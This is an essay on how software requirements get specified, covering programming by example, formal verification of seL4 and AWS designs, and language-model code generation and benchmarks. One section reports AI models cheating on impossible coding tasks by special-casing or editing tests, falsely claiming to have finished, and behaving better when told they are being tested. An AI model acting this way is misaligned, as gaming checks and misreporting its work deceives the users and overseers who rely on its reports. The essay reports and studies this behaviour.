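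In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues went further and had the system ask questions. Their 29 participants, whose programming experience ranged from none to almost twenty years, extracted data from three text files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log of biology experiments. With the basic interface, they highlighted examples and saw the results. A second interface also described the inferred program in English and offered alternatives for each part of it. A third showed places where likely programs produced different results and asked what to highlight there. In a list of authors, for example, it might offer "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards".

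The researchers checked 6 to 13 informative values in each file and did not tell participants about their mistakes. Both additions significantly reduced errors without changing how long the tasks took. Participants slightly preferred the questions for confidence in the result. That surprised the researchers, because users of a related Microsoft tool had complained that they couldn't see what it was doing. When Microsoft let them display the program, one user replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

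The system drew its questions from only ten alternatives to the top-ranked program, so the right answer could be missing from the options. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addressed a related weakness in earlier systems, which compared programs only on a fixed collection of inputs. Two programs can agree on all of those inputs and still differ on new data.

Their system, Socrates, asks about imaginary situations. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and she edits one photo as an example. Her edit also fits "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". An earlier system might have asked her to edit another photo, perhaps one with a large crowd. Socrates instead describes a photo with three people whose hair, expression and position differ, and asks which of them should stay unblurred. To construct the question,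 it looks for a situation in which many of the remaining programs disagree. It then sorts the programs by what they would do there and merges them into at most four groups of similar size, so that any answer rules out a large share of them. TiCoder, a tool that asks users to approve tests for code written by a language model, uses a similar idea.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks with tables, structured data files and images. Each task began with two examples and a set of candidate programs that was guaranteed to include the intended one. Socrates found the intended program every time, while earlier methods found it 76% to 86% of the time. It needed between four and six questions on average. By the counting argument, a question with four answers provides at most two bits, so singling out one of 319 candidates, the average number in the image-search tasks, should take about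 four questions. Socrates took 4.0 on those tasks, and 4.4 on the table tasks, where there were 50 candidates and about three questions would have been ideal.

In those tests, however, a computer that knew the intended program answered every question correctly. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 64.1% when a system asked them to supply outputs for chosen inputs. If mistakes are independent, someone who is right 88.5% of the time will answer four questions in a row correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 17% for someone who is right 64.1% of the time. After a single wrong answer, Socrates discards every program that conflicts with it, including the one the user wanted. Any program it then selects will be wrong, even though it fits all of the user's answers.

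### Do users notice a wrong program?

Users often don't notice errors in the output of inferred programs. Mayer and colleagues quote Excel textbook author John Walkenbach, who called FlashFill a great concept but warned of "exceptions that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully". Their study supports this. Participants could keep correcting the output until they thought it was finished, so most of the errors the researchers counted were ones participants had missed. In the biology log, a straightforward extraction overlooked one of five experiments, and a participant who missed this would have left more than 140 wrong entries in the table.

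People who notice a problem may also misjudge its cause. In the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, five participants blamed their own examples when the system that picked at random kept guessing wrongly. All five conveyed the same pattern to the other system.

In all three user studies, the researchers also told participants what to aim for, by showing them the target pattern, a sample of the finished table or a written description. The participants only had to communicate that goal and recognise it. Someone working on their own spreadsheet may not have decided what counts as a surname until a name like García Márquez comes up. A highlighted cell or a well-chosen question can prompt that decision, so both are useful for validation as well as for choosing between programs.

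A system can sometimes catch a mistake in the specification. One user of Gulwani's prototype gave three examples of names and misspelled Kimberly as "Kimberley" in one of them. No simple program fitted all three, so the system set that example aside, found a program for the other two and prompted the user to check whether they had meant "Kimberly". This works only when the examples conflict. If the misspelled name had been the only example, the system would have had nothing to compare it with.

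Errors are hardest to notice when a program gives the right results for the wrong reason. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, had weekly statistics on visits to a website and wanted to count only the visits to pages in a folder called "pictures". Zorn gave a few examples, and the resulting program counted correctly. Gulwani then looked at the program and found that it counted the slashes in each address instead of checking for the word "pictures". This worked because the pages in that folder happened to be the only ones with six slashes. If someone had later added a subfolder for publications, the program would have started counting visits to those pages too. Checking the original results would not have revealed the error, because they were all correct. A model trained against a single benchmark can also do well for irrelevant reasons.

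## The cost of formal specification

A formal specification would have ruled out the program that counted slashes, but Ben Zorn would have had to write one for a task that needed only a few examples. The effort is easier to justify when a mistake could crash a machine or lose a customer's data. For example, a research team in Australia specified an entire operating-system kernel and proved that it met the specification, while engineers at Amazon specified only the designs of their most delicate systems.

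### A kernel with a proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code follows its specification. seL4 is a microkernel, which handles a few basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves the rest to ordinary software. Unlike DEDALUS, which derived its programs by itself, seL4 relied on people to write the specification and the code and to guide the proof, while a theorem prover called Isabelle checked every step.

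The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each request that a program can make, but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into Isabelle's language. They wrote the third description, the C code, by hand for speed. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one.

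| Part | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 13,000, generated from 5,700 of Haskell | 2 person-years for the Haskell, 3 person-months for the translator |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | 55,000 | 3 person-years |
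| Proof tools and libraries | not counted separately | 9 person-years |

The abstract specification took about 1.5% of the total 22.7 person-years, while the two proofs took almost half and the tools most of the rest. Some of the Haskell work was also specification, since it settled how the kernel should behave. Even if all the Haskell work counts as specification, the share is only about 11%.

Those figures still understate the work of specifying, because the team also corrected the specifications during the proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the proof linking the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof about that code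 uncovered 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification.

Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that the proof cannot show that the specification describes what users expect. It does rule out some faults that nobody wants in any kernel, such as crashes and infinite loops, provided that the compiler, the hardware and a few unproved parts work correctly. Developers can ask for those guarantees without working out what a particular customer wants.

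Secrecy was harder to specify. Suppose a specification allows a kernel to return either 0 or 1. Code that returns one bit of someone's password satisfies that specification, because either value is allowed, but it leaks part of the password. To prove that programs could not learn each other's secrets, the team had to remove such open choices from the abstract specification wherever a program could observe the result. This change and the repairs it required in the earlier proofs took 18.5 person-months, more than four times the effort of writing the original specification.

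The secrecy proof revealed information leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team closed most of them by requiring users to configure the system in certain ways, such as disabling interrupts from devices other than the timer, so secrecy now depends on users getting the configuration right. The proof also gives very little assurance against timing leaks, because its models do not represent time.

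### Designs at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores customers' data on many machines, some of which are always failing. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how AWS engineers began specifying such systems in 2011 using TLA+, a language based on set theory and logic. They write down the properties the system must have, an abstract version of the design, and the events that can happen around it, such as lost messages, broken disks and operators' actions. Safety properties include never losing committed data, and liveness properties include eventually responding to each request. A program called a model checker explores every possible order of events in a limited version of the system and reports any that violates a property.

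Suppose a server tells a customer that it has stored a record before copying the record to a second server. If the first server fails before making the copy and the second takes over, the record is lost. A careful reviewer would spot this bug because it takes only a few steps. The worst bug in DynamoDB, a database Amazon launched in 2012, was much harder to see. Tim Rath, who designed the database's replication, had tested it under simulated network faults and written informal proofs that caught several mistakes. He then learned the specification language TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a way to lose data that took at least 35 steps and had gone unnoticed in design reviews, code reviews and testing.

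Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, formally specified an algorithm with a bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found it in seconds. It then found that the team's fix, which had already passed review, failed under a different sequence of events.

Newcombe and colleagues list six specifications, between 102 and 939 lines long, and five of them led engineers to bugs. The sixth, for a data structure in a lock manager, improved confidence in the design but missed a liveness bug, because even an exhaustive search covers only the properties engineers choose to check, and they had not checked liveness.

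The engineers specified designs rather than code because the code contained too much detail and they knew of no tool that could verify or generate code for systems of that size. Checking the design was still useful, because a coding error is very unlikely to repair a broken design. When colleagues asked how to be sure that the code matched the verified design, the engineers answered "we do not know". Since 2023, AWS has had a tool that partly checks this by comparing records from running systems with their specifications.

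Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers at every level got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks, though some had learned it on evenings and weekends and may have been unusually keen. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that many others struggled as use spread, apparently because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS therefore turned to P, an existing language that it has developed further since 2019. A design in P consists of components that change state and send each other messages, which is how engineers who build services already think. They can also use the same P specification for simulation, testing and monitoring, so the effort of writing it serves several purposes.

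Specifying made up a far larger share of the human work at Amazon than in the seL4 project, because the model checker did the searching. Yet Rath needed only a couple of weeks to learn the language and write the specification, while the seL4 team spent four months on the abstract specification alone. The comparison is rough, since Rath specified an abstract design, which leaves out much of what a kernel's specification must include.

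### Why most software has no formal specification

Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 62 industrial projects that had used formal specification or related techniques (*Formal Methods*, 2009). Respondents reported better quality in 92% of the projects and worse quality in none. The work took less time in 35% and more in 12%, but for over half of the projects respondents reported no effect or had no data. The researchers recruited respondents partly through their own contacts and note that dissatisfied users were probably under-represented.

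Despite these results, formal methods remained uncommon outside critical systems. Woodcock and colleagues mention the high cost of a first project, awkward tools, and the lack of convincing evidence about costs. In the *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, 31 people in US aerospace named education, tools and the industrial environment, such as contracts and schedules, as the main barriers. According to a presentation by Schwiderski-Grosche and a colleague (2023), even AWS, one of the main industrial users of TLA+, had applied it to only "dozens of projects" in more than ten years.

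Formal notation is also easy to misread. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. To state that a server must respond to each request, an engineer might write:

always (request → eventually response)

Suppose the server receives a hundred requests, then sends one response and nothing more. The formula is true, because every request has a response after it. The engineer needed to number the requests and require a response to each one.

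"Until" causes a different problem. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used temporal logic, the formula for "the door is locked until the alarm sounds" is false if the alarm never sounds, although many English speakers would accept the sentence. The formula is true if the door stays locked after the alarm sounds, although many people would expect the door to open. Greenman and Nelson (2022) studied misconceptions about LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*. A misread formula is usually still well-formed, so a model checker will accept and test it.

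Someone who reads the notation fluently may still not know what to write. One respondent to the 2009 survey blamed a cost increase mostly on incomplete information about how the software should behave. Once the code existed, the required behaviour was clear and the formal work was fairly straightforward. This fits Swartout and Balzer's argument that people learn what they want partly by building it.

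The team that formally specified Mondex, a smart card that held electronic cash, had a similar experience. They had little difficulty putting the existing design into formal notation. They found it much harder to write a short security policy stating that no money could appear or disappear, in a form that the design provably satisfied. While attempting the proof, they found a security flaw in one of the card's protocols, and the designers fixed it.

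Specifying can also take a much larger share of the effort than it did for seL4. The developers of Tokeneer, a secure entry system for the US National Security Agency, used 22% of their 260 person-days on requirements and specification and 29% on coding and proving the core. For FeliCa, a payment chip for mobile phones, the formal specification ran to about 40,000 lines and its tests to another 60,000, together almost as long as the program. Work on the specification exposed 278 defects in the requirements and specifications. Reviewers found 162 of them by reading, and the team found the other 116 by running test cases on the specification, which it could execute before it had a finished product.

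### Where the remaining errors were

If proofs only moved errors, verified systems should have few mistakes in the proved code and correspondingly more elsewhere. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that spread data across several servers and had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and ran tests that duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and simulated other faults.

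The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although they had spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included them. Mature systems without proofs had many known protocol bugs.

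The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Verdi's server treated each network read as a complete request and crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, the proof did not cover memory use, and a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

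IronFleet's specification did not require protection against duplicate requests. If a customer's request to deposit $10 arrives twice, the account should grow by only $10, and IronFleet's code did handle such repeats. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the guarantee they intended did not include this protection. Both sides agreed that the specification lacked this requirement but disagreed about whether it should have included it.

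The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who sees a post about a new photo can also see the photo, but it checked for the post a second time, so the check could never fail.

All 16 bugs were in specifications, assumptions or tools rather than in the verified protocols. But most of the shim-layer bugs could just as easily have occurred in an unverified system, because a network read can return half a request whether or not anyone has proved the protocol correct. Only the five bugs in specifications and verification tools depended on the system being verified. The results therefore fit better with proof eliminating one kind of error and leaving others in place than with proof moving errors elsewhere. They do not show how large the reduction was, because the researchers had no unverified versions of the three systems for comparison.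 Three research prototypes are also a small sample. Encouragingly, IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs.

### When proof becomes cheap

Proof was taking less human effort well before language models. Woodcock and colleagues give figures for two driverless railways in Paris, whose developers wrote the safety-critical software in a formal language called B. For Métro Line 14, which opened in 1998, the developers needed 27,800 proofs and spent 7.1 person-months on those the automatic prover could not complete. For the Roissy airport shuttle, in use since 2007, they needed 43,610 proofs but spent only 4.6 person-months. Human effort per proof fell by almost 60%, while the amount of B per line of final code fell by only 13%. Lines of B are a crude measure of specification work, since they include design steps as well as requirements, but these figures suggest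 that the effort of proving fell much faster than the effort of specifying.

AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, including proofs of famous theorems. Much of the work on seL4 suits them. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which are statements that stay true however the kernel is used, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". Invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof linking the two specifications. An AI system can propose hundreds of invariants and discard those whose proofs fail. Isabelle rejects invalid proofs, so nobody needs to read the valid ones. There is no such automatic check for whether a specification expresses what people want.

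If AI had done all the proving and tool-building for seL4, 2.7 person-years of work would have remained. The abstract specification would still have taken four months, but its share of the work would have risen from 1.5% to about 12%. People would also have had to settle some of the disagreements between the two specifications, since a failed proof does not show which one is wrong. Two hours of human judgement on each of the roughly 250 bug fixes would have added about three person-months.

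Brooker and Desai expect language models to also help developers write formal models and specifications, which would lower the barrier of learning an unfamiliar notation. They give no figures for the time saved. Knowing the notation would not have helped the Mondex team decide which security policy to write. Assumptions about a system's surroundings also remain a problem. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026), by the testing company Antithesis, is about programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. It warns that formal specifications are rarely complete, and that code written by people or language models is only as reliable as the implementors' assumptions.

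Making proofs less work can still make specifying easier, because it lets people change their minds. When the seL4 team redesigned how programs reply to messages, the change affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying it again took about a person-year. When a change takes that much work, a team has a strong reason to keep a specification it regrets. If an AI system could redo the proof overnight, the team could try the new design and go back if it turned out worse.

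When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes practical to look for gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and runs the verification again. If the program still passes, either the missing part was unnecessary or the specification is too weak. A machine could run this test on every line of a large system and list the suspicious cases, but people would still have to decide which ones matter, and IronFleet's developers and the researchers who tested it could not agree about one such case.

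## Code generated from requests in ordinary language

Most software has no formal specification. Somebody describes what they want in a sentence or two, and a programmer works out the rest. Language models can now do the programmer's part from the same kind of description. In the 1970s, Balzer's group had to translate such sentences by hand before its program could fill in the missing details.

A language model writes code piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the request and the code so far. The model can finish a program without listing the possible readings of the request. Lahiri shows that a typical model, when asked to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, writes a single line that keeps one copy of each number. A user who wanted to drop all copies of any repeated number gets no hint that the request had a second reading.

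The user could have ruled out the first reading by specifying that every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. But someone who hasn't noticed the ambiguity has no reason to add these conditions.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the model made a mistake. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes a request for a function that returns true if a text contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. Language models sometimes write programs that accept "aa_bb_cc". The benchmark counts these as wrong because its reference solution accepts exactly two sequences. Many human programmers would have done the same as the models, since the request doesn't specify two sequences.

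### Asking where the programs disagree

TiCoder, described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), looks for such gaps before it shows the user any code. A language model writes several candidate programs and, separately, several tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks whether the right program should pass it. It discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer and picks another test. After a set number of questions, or when no tests are left, it gives the user the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

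Suppose the model has written three programs for the underscore exercise, and three tests that each expect the function to accept a certain text. Each test divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one.

| Text | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello_world | accepts | rejects | rejects | 1/2 |
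| aa_bb_cc | accepts | accepts | rejects | 1/2 |
| aa_bb | accepts | accepts | accepts | 0 |

A user who wants exactly two lowercase sequences says no to "aa_bb_cc", which eliminates both A and B. If TiCoder starts with "Hello_world" instead, which has the same score, the "no" eliminates only A, and TiCoder has to ask a second question. The user can also answer that the result is undefined, for example if a test takes the square root of a negative number, and TiCoder then discards nothing.

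Without any answers from the user, TiCoder would rank program A first, because it orders programs by how many of the model's own tests they pass. Like the programs, those tests are guesses about what the user wants, and two of the three are wrong. An earlier method, CodeT, also ranks programs using model-written tests, without consulting the user. Fakhoury and colleagues argue that this gives users no more reason to trust the code than if it came straight from the model.

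TiCoder is least likely to catch a misunderstanding when the model strongly favors one reading of the request. If every candidate program follows the same reading, every test scores zero, and nothing prompts TiCoder to check the other reading with the user. Suppose that nine in ten of the programs a model writes for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number. The chance that five programs all do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so most users who wanted the other reading would not see it among the candidates. With twenty programs, the chance falls to about 12%. Generating more candidates takes little compute, but it doesn't help if the model never writes a program that follows the user's reading.

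### Do the questions help?

The earlier paper *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) measured how soon TiCoder proposes a test that matches the user's intent. It took an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python exercises. Fakhoury and colleagues later tried four language models on the same two benchmarks. Within five questions, the share of exercises where the first suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. In that experiment, a computer with access to the reference solution answered the questions instead of a person.

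They also ran a study with 15 people. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but according to the study's own list, six worked in industry and nine in academia. Each of them did three MBPP exercises. For each exercise the researchers had prepared one correct program and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The participants had up to 15 minutes to decide whether any of the programs they saw was correct, and if so which. They used a different assistant for each exercise:

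- The first assistant showed all five programs.
- The second asked whether two tests should pass or fail, and discarded programs accordingly.
- The third gave the inputs of the same two tests and asked for the right outputs.

Participants judged correctly 40% of the time with the first assistant, 84% with the second and 64% with the third. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. They also reported considerably less mental effort with either version of TiCoder, and the tests did not make the work significantly slower.

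The gain from 40% to 84% is large, but each figure comes from only about 15 judgements on three small exercises. The researchers had also chosen tests certain to eliminate at least one faulty program, and the descriptions were clearer than those in the benchmark. For the underscore exercise, participants read that the text should consist of two sequences joined with a single underscore. This wording had already resolved the ambiguity, so they could tell which answer to give. The study is good evidence that a few tests help people recognise code that meets a clear description, but it provides less evidence about people who have not decided what they want.

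In one exercise, the task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer in a test approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Recognising the right answer was evidently easier than producing it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the test had given 3 as the answer, some people might have approved it, and TiCoder would then have discarded every correct program, as Socrates does after a wrong answer. They therefore consider it essential to let users skip questions.

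### Test suites as specifications

A TiCoder user approves a handful of tests, but large software projects have thousands, and researchers use them to grade AI agents. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. Some of these check that the agent has fixed the issue, and others that it hasn't broken anything else. The agent is therefore graded against a different specification from the one it was given.

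The tests used to judge generated code often don't match the written request. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

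One issue was a request to make a code-diagramming tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. Another task came from a change that fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one. Agents often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

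The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected for review, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or solutions, which are public and so can end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in a particular release of the software. Memory of this kind works like a very good prior, but only for projects whose history was in the training data. A high score could therefore mean either that a model can infer what developers would want or that it has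 memorised what they did. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. Some tests were too strict or too lenient, and some requests left out requirements or pointed toward the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

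The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only about 66% of the tasks sound. An agent that solved all of those, plus the 9.4% faulted mainly for lenient tests, would score only about 75%. The top-scoring agent must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose requests were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, as a good colleague would. It may also have remembered or copied the solutions.

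OpenAI attributes the flaws to where the tasks came from. Issues and code changes in open-source projects come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and the tests check the particular change that resulted. The benchmark keeps the first message and the final tests but leaves out the discussion in between, where people settled much of what they wanted.

The same review suggests that checking specifications is getting easier. OpenAI's agents ran tests and read nearby code to decide whether an ambiguity was real or whether the project's conventions resolved it. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a task the automated filter had flagged. The agents identified lenient tests as a problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, but they still missed many others. To see that a test is too lenient, a reviewer has to think of a requirement the test leaves out, and people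 have the same difficulty with an incomplete formula.

### Passing the tests and being wanted

A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's software, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written PRs from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each PR.

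The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the AI approval rates by 68%, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes did not really fix the issue, and others broke unrelated code. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. No test in the benchmark covers these conventions, and the issues rarely mention them, but maintainers have to work with the code afterwards.

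These results don't measure what current agents can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Each model had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which suggests progress on unstated standards. The study does show how much of the maintainers' intent the tests leave out, and a more capable agent does not change that.

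The low approval rate for the human changes suggests that the maintainers' intent isn't entirely stable either. The rate may be low partly because they were reviewing old changes without their usual automated checks. But they rated about 85% of those changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, which led METR to conclude that the final decision is partly subjective. Maintainers would therefore still reject some changes from an agent that had learned their standards perfectly.

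METR found that the tests wrongly rejected a valid change in only one of the 27 issues it checked. This is compatible with OpenAI's review because the two measured different things. OpenAI selected difficult tasks and counted those whose tests could reject a correct solution, whether or not any agent had written one. METR examined changes that had failed, many of which were wrong. The same benchmark can therefore be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others.

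### When no honest solution exists

A specification can also demand something impossible. Manna and Waldinger's method would then have found no proof, but a coding agent can respond in several ways. Suppose a user asks for a program that keeps one copy of each number, but a test expects 1, 3, 4 for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The agent can report the contradiction, write a program that returns the expected answer for that one list, or change the test. Developers deliberately give agents impossible tasks to detect cheating, since any solution that passes must involve it.

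*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., May 2026) cites results from two developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task 29% of the time. These figures measure different behaviour, so they can't be used to rank the models. The false reports are arguably worse for the user. A cheat such as a program that recognises one particular list looks odd to anyone who reads the code, but people who delegate a task often read only the report.

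Telling the model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of test results published by Anthropic, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to cheat. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). The instruction is extra specification that few people would think to give a human colleague. Users have to supply it because the model's expectations about what they want are too weak.

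Newer models have improved on related behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. In November, a preliminary test of Claude Fable 5.2, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used tasks that an agent could solve honestly but that also offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5.

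The same post gives a reason to doubt the 10%. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The statement made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If a model behaves better when its prompt indicates that it is being tested, its test results will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. In some attempts Fable 5.2 also described its solution inaccurately, but convincingly enough that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grading.

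### Long tasks from short requests

Language models could not do much of what they now do if they usually misread what people want. Given a short request, current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The devices are better evidence than the other two examples that the model can infer intent, because designing something new involves many decisions that nobody has written down. In a migration, the old program shows what the new one should do, and a theorem comes with an exact statement.

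Suppose that a day's work involves 50 choices that matter to the user but that the request leaves open. If an agent infers the user's preference correctly 90% of the time, independently for each choice, it gets all 50 right in about one task in 200. At 99% it succeeds in about 60% of tasks, and at 99.9% in about 95%. An agent that regularly delivers what people want from a day's work must therefore either be right about nearly all the choices that matter or face far fewer than 50 of them, and in both cases the user has had to specify very little.

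In an existing project, the agent can also read the code, documentation and tests, which contain thousands of earlier decisions about names, error messages and the handling of unusual input. An agent that follows those conventions relies on specification work that other people did, often for other purposes. Nobody has to repeat that work for each request, much as Amphion's astronomers did not have to formalise geometry because somebody else already had. An agent starting a new project for a new user has only its prior to supplement the request.

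These successes do not show how often users accept a product that contains a wrong guess. Lahiri describes the spread of "vibe coding", in which people ask for software in ordinary language and accept the result with little or no review. A program that keeps one copy of each number will satisfy such a user until the difference matters. Counting accepted products therefore overstates how well agents infer intent. The METR study probably understates it, because its models had no chance to respond to comments.

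Because code takes little effort to generate, an agent can also build two versions instead of guessing or asking the user an abstract question. When a choice seems important and nothing in the project indicates what the user wants, the agent can build both options and let the user pick one after seeing where their results differ.

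## Formal specifications written by language models

A language model that can write a program from a request can also write a formal specification from the same request. A verifier can then check the program against the specification for every possible input, and nobody has to learn the notation that put many Amazon engineers off TLA+. This is the most direct reply to the claim that automation still leaves people to write the specifications. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how often the generated specification matches what the user meant, and on who notices when it doesn't.

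### From a request to a check

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of a program's result whenever the program finishes. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues gave language models the comments that describe a function and asked for postconditions that a computer can check each time the function runs. One function in a Java library is supposed to wrap text so that no line exceeds a given width. GPT-4 used the function's documentation to write a check that no line of the output is longer than that width. The check caught a bug that made some lines too long.

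The researchers tried the method on 525 historical bugs from Java projects in the Defects4J collection. Two models, each prompted in two ways, together caught 64, or about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47. An older tool, Daikon, infers postconditions by watching a program run, so it tends to record what the code does rather than what it is meant to do. For a function that should never return a negative number, Daikon inferred that the result was always close to 1 or 1.5, because the tests had produced only those values. A language model wrote that the result must be at least zero.

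A postcondition counted as a catch only if it failed on the faulty code and passed every test on the corrected code. A developer hunting for an unknown bug has no corrected code to compare with. In the best combination, 73% of the postconditions compiled and 39% passed the tests on correct code, so nearly half of those that compiled would have raised false alarms for somebody to sort through. Current models would presumably do better than GPT-4, which is old.

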